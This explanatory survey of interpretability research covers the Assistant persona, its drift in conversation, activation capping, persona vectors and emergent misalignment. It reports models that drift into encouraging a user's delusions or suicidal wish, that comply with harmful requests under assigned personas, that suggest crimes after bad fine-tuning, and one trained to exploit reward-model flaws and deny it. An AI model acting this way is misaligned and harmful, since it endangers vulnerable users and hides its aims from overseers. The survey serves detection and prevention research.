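Lu and colleagues then looked at individual messages. They turned each of about 15,000 user messages per model into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and used linear regression to predict where the next answer would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance. These kinds of message had the strongest effects:

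| Answers stayed close to the Assistant | Answers moved away from the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist | Pressure to reflect on itself, such as complaints that it is "still hedging" |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular personal voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures, such as describing how the user's hands shook in a pottery class |

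The same embeddings explained only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a model that has drifted should return when the user asks for something practical. In one example, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back into the Assistant's range after it had been playing a criminal. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

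The regression can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the conversation before it, though. A message about grief usually comes after several turns about grief, and the simulated user writes each message in reply to the model. Putting the same message into a coding conversation would show how much effect it has by itself.

It is also uncertain whether the user model contributes to the drift. The pottery message could cause drift because the model infers that the user is distressed, or because an intimate message makes an intimate reply more likely. Lu and colleagues measured the messages and the persona, but not the inference that might connect them.

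An experiment on a smaller model suggests that how readily the Assistant becomes theatrical depends partly on whose feelings a message is about. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B everyday messages rewritten to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, about the user, or about a third person. They tracked a sparse autoencoder feature that is normally active when the model tells a story or plays a role. The feature rarely fired with the default Assistant, but it fired more often when strong emotions concerned the user (2.6%) or the model (1.7%) than when they concerned someone else (0.8%). For stress, the rate reached 23%. In these cases the Assistant sometimes became theatrical and even wrote stage directions, and suppressing features of this kind moved it back toward its usual style. The effect was immediate in Gemma, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted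 into it over several turns.

A model that has left the Assistant persona may also respond more strongly to the user's next message. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), simulated user messages changed the internal scores for a chatbot's behaviour more when it had a role-play persona than when it was the Assistant.

Coding may keep models in character less well than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected real programming sessions, one of them with 9,643 steps. The researchers copied a session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the Assistant than after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. One model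 named Python as its favourite after the session but said it had no preferences after the filler.

The effect was often present at the first point they measured, so session length doesn't explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues. The two teams measured different things. A model's activations may stay close to the Assistant while it fixes code, even if the same session makes it answer personal questions more freely. Naming a favourite language is also a much milder change than encouraging a user's delusions.

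### When drift leads to harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. They gave the models a role and an innocent question, recorded their position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The further a model was from the Assistant end after the first answer, the more likely it was to comply (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Distance alone doesn't determine the result, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon often gave harmful answers.

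The harm can also develop without anyone trying to cause it. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting, and Qwen's position on the axis fell. When the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama gradually became a distressed user's sole companion and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

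### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the Assistant could prevent some of these answers, but it would also change answers that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the Assistant end:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's score along the axis, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If the score is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change.

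Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold τ is 5. The activation (5, 6) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, which is above the threshold, so capping doesn't change it. The activation (1, 3) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the threshold, so capping changes it to (1, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 4.6), which scores 5. Capping doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to v, so the model keeps whatever information that part contains.

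The best results came from setting τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in their role-play data, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They applied the cap at every token in a block of middle to late layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character, though Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%. If the success rates without the cap matched those in the steering test, about 26% to 35% of these prompts would still have worked with it.

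Capping didn't reduce performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results might be less favourable on new tests.

They also replayed the harmful conversations with capping on. Qwen now hedged about its consciousness and no longer encouraged the user's delusions. Llama treated the other user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused messages that users had written in reply to the uncapped model, so they can't show how a real user would have responded to the capped one.

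### An axis measured in English

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. This smaller set was enough to reproduce Lu and colleagues' English axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. The other languages' axes were less similar to the English one, from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Chance variation explains little of the gap for Swahili, because two separate Swahili extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.886.

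The similarity averaged 0.85 in high-resource languages and 0.58 in low-resource ones, meaning those with little text on the web. The axis also tended to be shorter in languages with less text. Yoo and colleagues confirmed this with a second method, which contrasts the Assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis. The resulting vectors averaged 17.5 in length in high-resource languages and 8.9 in low-resource ones.

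A shorter vector means the model's activations differ less between the Assistant and other characters. The Assistant may be less distinct in those languages, but the model may also be worse at playing the other characters. In low-resource languages, the judge model rated only 38% of role-play answers as fully in character, compared with 82% in high-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues built their main axes only from fully in-character answers, which should reduce the effect of poor role-play if the judge is equally reliable in every language. Chinese doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the longest axis but a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one.

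These differences limit what the English axis can measure. If a conversation in Swahili moves the activations 10 units along the Swahili axis, the score on the English axis changes by only 10 × 0.378 ≈ 3.8, so a monitor that uses the English axis could miss most of the drift.

An English threshold for capping also doesn't carry over to other languages. In all 30 other languages, the default Assistant's average activation was below the threshold, so capping would change ordinary answers. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default Assistant is already closer to role-play in low-resource languages. But the activation may be lower because the text is in another language, whatever character the model is playing. Comparing the default Assistant's activation with that of role-play answers in the same language would separate these explanations.

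In nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English axis. This gap is much smaller than the difference in direction between the axes might suggest, so the English axis still captures something that the languages share.

### What the definition builds in

The default Assistant is bound to score higher on the Assistant Axis than the average role, because the axis is the difference between their average activations. A "pirate axis", made by subtracting the other characters' average activations from a pirate's, would separate pirates just as reliably. The evidence that the Assistant is special comes from the PCA, which found the direction without using the default Assistant's activations.

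Even so, two choices may have favoured that result. PCA finds the greatest variation in its data, and the list of roles included many sober professionals and many fantastical creatures. The data also included answers in which the model took on some features of a role but still described itself as an AI. The 275 roles produced at least 377 vectors, so at least 102 roles must have supplied one vector from such answers and another from answers fully in character. The contrast between the two was therefore already in the data. Repeating the PCA with only the fully in-character vectors would show how much this matters.

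The axis may also partly measure style. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each end of the English axis makes Qwen more likely to produce. The Assistant end favoured words such as "recommendations" and "assistance", while the other end favoured Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever". A text floor would be useful here too, because the words alone are probably enough to identify many role-play answers. Style alone is less able to explain the steering results, because a model that answers as an economist who claims to come from São Paulo has changed its identity as well as its vocabulary.

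One direction also leaves out most of the differences between characters, including the one between the angel and the demon. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied about 2,000 personas in three smaller models and estimated that their activations vary in 15 to 23 dimensions. They also found that the personas lie on a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them can pass through activations that don't correspond to any persona. When they used distances between activations to predict which of two personas behaved more like a third, straight-line distance was right 61% to 62% of the time and distance along the surface 66% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The curvature therefore matters, but a straight line is a reasonable first approximation.

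Finally, the subtraction cancels anything the Assistant shares with the roles. Danilov and colleagues found that role-play characters keep many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples, whether the model was the Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. Such a habit might barely affect a model's position on the Assistant Axis, so a model could score as a normal Assistant while telling a distressed user what they want to hear.

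## Trait directions and learned features of the assistant

Detecting flattery in a model that otherwise behaves like the normal Assistant requires a direction for flattery itself. A direction for one character trait of the assistant is called a persona vector. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a largely automatic way to build one from a written description of the trait. (A different Chen and colleagues built the dashboard for user attributes.) With sparse autoencoders, researchers instead get the features first and then have to find out which of them affect the Assistant's character.

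### Building a sycophancy vector

For sycophancy, the description could be that the assistant agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. A language model expands this into opposing system prompts, a set of questions and a scoring guide. The choice of that model seems to matter little, since *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors built with prompts from small open models also worked well. The procedure, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, then goes like this:

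- Write five system prompts that tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and five that tell it to give an honest assessment.
- Ask the model 20 questions under each prompt, such as what it thinks of a plan the user is proud of.
- Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100, once for sycophancy and once for coherence.
- Discard incoherent answers and those in which the model didn't follow its system prompt.
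- Average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) built a sycophancy vector for Llama-3.2-3B in nearly the same way, from 400 answers. It kept answers to "positive" prompts only if the judge scored them above 50, and answers to "negative" prompts only if they scored below 50. Lu and colleagues scaled the method up to extract vectors for 240 traits, from *speculative* to *acerbic*.

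The prompts and questions used to build a trait vector determine what it captures. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation*, built two sycophancy vectors for a small Gemma model, one from prompts about checking a user's arithmetic and one from more general prompts. The arithmetic vector almost completely prevented the model from learning to endorse wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the general vector worked less well. So there may be no single sycophancy direction that works equally well in every setting.

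### Predicting, tracking and flagging

The activation at the last token before the reply is available before the model writes anything, so its score along the vector can be used to predict the trait in the reply. *Neural Transparency* used vectors for sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and toxicity to show people the likely effects of a system prompt they had written.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used an altruism vector in Qwen2.5-7B to test how well scores along the vector track behaviour. The model played six economic games with instructions that encouraged generosity or self-interest, or with no instructions. Encouraging generosity raised both the judge's ratings and the vector scores. But the scores were about the same with selfish instructions as with none, so the vector may measure altruism but not its opposite. Sun and Zhang averaged the activations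 over finished answers, so they tested whether the vector measures behaviour, not whether it predicts it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and to filter the training data. For monitoring, one compares the model's average score before and after fine-tuning. For filtering, one can compare the scores of the dataset's answers with those of the answers the model would have written itself. In the toy example, where the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the dataset's answers have an average activation of (5, 6) and the model's own have (2, 2). The scores are 7.8 and 2.8, so training on this dataset would probably push the model toward the trait.

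### Adding the trait during training

Persona vectors can also be used to prevent a trait from developing. Preventative steering adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, whereas the more obvious method is to subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs. Training changes the weights to make the examples more likely, and if the examples are sycophantic, one way to do that is to make the model more sycophantic in general. When the added vector already makes the model more sycophantic, the weights need to change less in that way to fit the examples.

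Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested preventative steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more, perhaps because it learns to answer even when its confidence is low. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering and subtracting the vector from the finished model could both bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction. Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

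The method did less well in an independent test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at different strengths, and also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a test called HarmBench:

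| Model | Vector | Trait score at full strength | Harmful requests met, no steering → full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

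Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Runjin Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may be why the traits only partly disappeared here. More surprisingly, steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Training on the hallucination data had apparently made the models much less likely to refuse, and steering may have prevented that change too. The vector also may not be specific to hallucination. It contrasts responses that make things up with responses that don't, and many of the latter presumably decline to answer, much as refusals do. Each result comes from a single training run. MMLU scores barely changed in any run, so a capability test alone would not have revealed the effect on refusals.

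### The features behind emergent misalignment

Building a persona vector requires knowing which trait to look for, which is a problem when training changes a model's character unexpectedly. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on incorrect advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

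To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text like that used to train GPT-4o in the first place. They gave the model 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and calculated for each feature

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on attempts to make the model play a character who ignores its rules. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

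Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the increase in this one feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning that rewards bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because that character is more likely to give such advice, but it also behaves badly in other situations.

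The features produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features made it give false answers.

Monitoring the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Retraining reversed the damage quickly. After 35 small training steps, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time if retrained on secure code, and 0.5% if retrained on correct health advice. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level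 after 180 steps.

Wang and colleagues note that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Without the test prompts, they would have had no direct way to check which of the 100 caused harm.

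Weakened features, as well as malicious ones, help explain emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and found several that realigned the model when raised again. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in four open models, with features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rising while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. They used a stricter comparison, measuring each misaligned model against one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. A feature that rises only because the text is about medicine rises in both models and cancels out.

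Vetter and colleagues found that one feature for a harmful jailbreak character made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They tested only eight questions, with 30 answers to each, so the exact rates may not hold for other questions. However, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B didn't reliably remove it from the fine-tuned versions. A feature can therefore produce a behaviour even if fine-tuning produced that behaviour in another way. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found a direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, but whether fine-tuning used it depended on the fine-tuning method.

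### A hidden objective in the Assistant's turns

Learned features have also revealed an aim that a model was trained to conceal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of them and to deny doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

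Anthropic researchers later examined this model's features. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost only where the text discussed the invented flaws, but it was active in all 100 short chats they tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the "Human" and "Assistant" labels and kept the words, it was active in only one. The features also affected the model's answers. Suppressing the group related to the flaws cut the probability of one habit, adding an unrequested verse about the poem the model had just written, from about 48% to 12%. The habit of adding chocolate depended mostly on other features that are active in recipes generally.

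The feature is active in every chat, which suggests that the aim had become part of the Assistant's character. But all the training to exploit the flaws used the chat format, so it may have tied the aim to the format's labels rather than to any idea of who the Assistant is. Giving the Assistant's turns to another character and checking whether the feature stays active would help distinguish these explanations.

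Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. It learned to hide its aim so well that automated questioning almost never produced a confession. They applied a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama, ranked its features by their total activity on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and inspected the top 20. One of them fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. In the ordinary Llama, the same feature is mainly active on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether people unaware of the aim could have found it this way.

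### The parts of the Assistant

The Assistant's ordinary traits, like an aim, may be active in every one of its turns. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov and colleagues searched Gemma 3 4B for the features that make a speaker behave like the Assistant. They compared the default Assistant, four role-played characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and requests to write a story about a character. They looked at the tokens between turns and the words "you" and "I" in an early, a middle and a late layer.

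Tens of thousands of features were active there. Danilov and colleagues discarded those that fired too rarely, were equally active everywhere or depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered with each of the rest in both directions, and a judge model described what changed. They found 15 features that bring out the Assistant, of three kinds:

| Kind | Effect of amplifying the feature | Number in the early, middle and late layer |
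|---|---|---|
| Traits | The character keeps its identity but offers help, reassures or comforts as the Assistant would | 1, 4, 1 |
| Nature | The character describes itself as an AI, or even as Google's Gemma | 3, 1, 1 |
| Appearance | The Assistant interrupts and comments on how it would play the role or write the story | 4, 0, 0 |

Three of the four appearance features could bring the Assistant back even after the character had spoken. These features aren't especially active when the Assistant is simply answering. One of them fires at the start of stories, where the Assistant could step in as a commentator but normally doesn't. None of 150 random directions produced any of the three effects, so strong steering alone doesn't explain them.

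### Whether the characters are the Assistant in disguise

On average, a trait feature was active in 81.8% of the Assistant samples and 56.6% of the role-play samples. In role-play, the feature for validating the user's feelings was almost always active for every character, while others were much less active. An early feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character, and was often active even for the janitor and the dog. In stories, all trait and nature features except this early one were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

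Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant's features and adds its own style, concepts and a more theatrical way of writing, rather than replacing the Assistant with an unrelated speaker. The four characters share many features in the early layer and diverge in later ones. The teacher is closest to the Assistant in style, but the robot has the strongest core of Assistant features. Danilov and colleagues repeated their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They leave open whether such a character is an altered Assistant, a separate speaker built partly from the same components, or something in between.

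The comparison with stories is weaker evidence because the situation changes along with the speaker. In the Assistant and role-play settings, a user describes a feeling or a problem and expects a reply. Many of the messages were identical in these two settings, with only the system prompt changed. The story requests contain no one who needs comforting, so a feature that produces comforting replies might be inactive there regardless of who is speaking. Having a distressed person speak to a character within the story could test this. The steering results partly address this concern, because most of the trait features had no effect on story characters even when Danilov and colleagues amplified them.

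All four role-played characters were also harmless, and each reply was only 50 tokens long. A model playing a villain might retain less of the Assistant persona, since fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment suppresses features for the assistant's identity.

### What labelled directions and learned features can find

Researchers can only build a persona vector for a trait that someone has named and that the model will demonstrate. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil assistant, there were no examples to average, and the standard method couldn't produce a vector for that trait. Steering toward sycophancy worked in both models, but steering toward traits such as "resourceful" or "goal-oriented" barely changed either one because both already showed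 them by default.

Some of this follows from the scale. A trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points, however well the vector works. Zeng and colleagues only steered toward the traits, and steering away from them would be a better test of whether the vectors control these defaults. (They also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so one of the two models was grading itself.)

Learned features can reveal things that nobody thought to name, such as the unexpected finding that bad car advice makes sarcasm features more active. But someone still has to choose which features to study. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to misalignment, and the size of the change didn't predict how strongly a feature could steer the model. They chose about 30 features per model by reading descriptions, and 20% of those caused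 misalignment. Random features from the same lists almost never did, so the descriptions were useful, but they would have missed a harmful feature with an unremarkable description.

A sparse autoencoder may also split one trait across several features or combine unrelated things in one feature, like the Llama feature for chemistry and reward models. The difference of means, by contrast, puts everything that separates the two sets of answers into one vector, which could explain why the hallucination vector also affects refusals.

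Trait directions and learned features can be used to check each other. Danilov and colleagues found 11 features that make text more literary when amplified and more like the Assistant's when suppressed. They then used other prompts to build a separate direction, similar to the Assistant Axis. Amplifying each feature moved the activations along this direction toward the characters, and suppressing it moved them back. Both shifts were larger than expected from the angle between the feature and the direction.

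### A character or a style of text

A sycophantic answer usually has a distinctive tone, with warm praise and many exclamation marks. The judge scores the text and the method averages over all its tokens, so a persona vector could represent this tone as easily as the disposition to agree. A text floor would help here too, but a behavioural test is more informative. If the vector represents a disposition, steering with it should also change choices that involve no style, such as choosing a sum of money.

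In Sun and Zhang's games, the altruism vector affects the model's decisions as well as its tone. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Without steering it gave $15 on average, and steering toward altruism raised the average to as much as $55. Its explanations also mentioned kindness more and "utility" less.

The result for forgiveness was different. As Sun and Zhang steered more strongly toward it, the judge rated the model as more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became *less* forgiving. In one, the model decided how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious $30 or so. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider what both could gain. The vector would have seemed to work in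 every game if they had looked only at the judge's ratings.

It is similarly unclear whether the misaligned-persona features represent a character or a style of text. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers but gave it no answers to imitate. Because the model had no examples whose style it could copy, this suggests that it drew on a malicious character already available to it. Some of these models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. However, Wang and colleagues describe the answers produced by the toxic persona feature as those of a comically evil character, which sounds as much like a genre as a disposition.

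Vetter and colleagues tested how much the content of the fine-tuning text matters. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning did change the models' behaviour after a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers.

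They suggest that the answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text is responsible. An effect of the format would fit the idea that the model learns a character, because a story about a villain teaches it how villains talk, while a villainous reply in the assistant's turn teaches it that the Assistant is a villain. An effect of the phrasing would point to the model learning a style. Rewriting the stories as questions and answers changed both the format and the phrasing, so separating their effects would require malicious answers written by people.

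## Whether user and assistant are represented by the same machinery

In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature is active on villains in ordinary text and can also make the Assistant misbehave, so the model seems to use one feature for both. It might use the same features for its users. A model could have a single set of features for traits such as hostility or distress and separately record who has each trait, or it could have one set for the user and another for the character it plays. With a single set, steering the Assistant to be less hostile could also make the model represent the user as less hostile.

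### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, in order to predict text by and about many people. In this account, training on conversations then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it.

On this view, this later training is evidence about who the Assistant is. A base model implicitly gives some probability to a helpful Assistant, some to a rude one and some to a manipulative one. Each training example raises the probability of characters likely to give that answer and lowers the probability of the others. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation can shift the probabilities further.

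Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Assistant is malicious rather than conscientious, and that a malicious Assistant is 20 times as likely to put a security hole in a user's code. One example of insecure code would then raise the probability that the Assistant is malicious to 69%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability would barely change. This would explain why training on insecure code stops causing broad misalignment when the prompts explicitly request it.

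The theory is about the Assistant, but its starting point also applies to users, because a base model that continues a forum thread has to predict every participant. Chat training then concentrates on the Assistant's turns, so how the model represents users may stay closer to what it learned in pretraining.

### Features shared between characters

Marks and colleagues cite features that are active both for the Assistant and for characters in stories as evidence for their theory. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when Claude or a character in a story faces an ethical dilemma. A feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the model withholds something it knows and when characters hide their feelings. Some shared features also affect behaviour. For example, amplifying a feature for secrecy or sarcasm makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic.

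Most features also seem to persist through chat training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the chat model. The Assistant Axis and the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining are consistent with this. But Marks and colleagues warn that features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, which would make reuse of pretrained features look more common than it is.

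These examples compare the Assistant with fictional characters, not with the user. A feature for inner conflict might also respond to any dilemma in the text, whoever faces it, just as a probe for wealth might respond to any mention of a Rolls-Royce.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether characters share a direction. The researchers trained a probe on the Assistant's preferences between tasks, then steered the model with the probe's direction under six persona prompts. Averaged across the personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when steered against it and about 95% of the time when steered toward it. On open-ended prompts, steering with the same direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

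This suggests that the direction represents the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. It may instead represent how closely the model follows its persona prompt, which would also explain why the evil persona became more evil. The model played all six characters, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also uses this direction for the preferences of someone it is talking to.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) develops the idea of shared directions into a hypothesis about a persona space, in which a model's character at any moment is a combination of many trait directions and stable regions correspond to coherent personas. If the user has a position in the same space, the model must also keep track of which position is the user's and which is the assistant's.

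### Keeping the speakers apart

*Slot Machines* (2026) studied how models keep track of several people or things in one text. It describes "slots" in the activations, one for the person or thing the text is currently describing and others for those described earlier. In some of the test conversations, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters.

One slot in the activations held a character that the current speaker had mentioned earlier. If the assistant describes Anna and the user then describes Ben, the slot holds Anna in later assistant turns and Ben in later user turns. The same slot therefore served both speakers. The researchers found no slot that held the user's characters, or the assistant's, throughout the conversation.

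The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves, so the model didn't seem to treat facts about either as special. This is good evidence of shared machinery for stated facts. A model could still have a dedicated representation for what it infers about a user from hints.

If inferred traits work the same way, a probe trained on the user's messages might measure the user's mood when applied to those messages but the Assistant's mood when applied to the reply.

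Models also have to distinguish what different people believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely a belief is from a particular agent's perspective. Successful probes for two perspectives would show that the model distinguishes their beliefs, but it could do so with shared or separate machinery.

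### The Assistant's preferences in the user's turn

If the user and the Assistant were represented by fully separate machinery, changing the Assistant should have little effect on how the model continues the user's text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. Claude would solve a probability problem if the coin landed heads, and write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

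The chat-trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Chat training therefore changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's turns.

One explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over to every character the model simulates. Alternatively, the model may have learned to predict events that suit the Assistant, without attributing any preference to the user. Or the preference may belong to the model itself rather than to any character.

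Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has goals outside its personas. The "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, holds that an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The "operating system" view, at the other, holds that the model is a neutral simulator and only the personas have goals.

An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about them. Bob's denial would be true, but the system as a whole would be deceiving the user.

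Such a mechanism could also select the character most likely to keep a particular user engaged. On Andreas's view, a belief about the user belongs to the Assistant character that the model plays. With this mechanism, information about the user would instead help determine which character the model plays, so a study of the Assistant's own beliefs could miss it.

### Writing the user's next message

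Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested how well models anticipate the user's reaction. They had 11 open models answer questions, then opened a new user turn and let the same model write it. A judge model counted the resulting message as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the conversation.

When the models always chose the most likely next token, they rarely wrote genuine follow-ups. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 41.6% in the smallest model to 96.8% in the largest, but at most 1% of the user messages were genuine follow-ups at any size. The three families failed in different ways:

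| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier prompt again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
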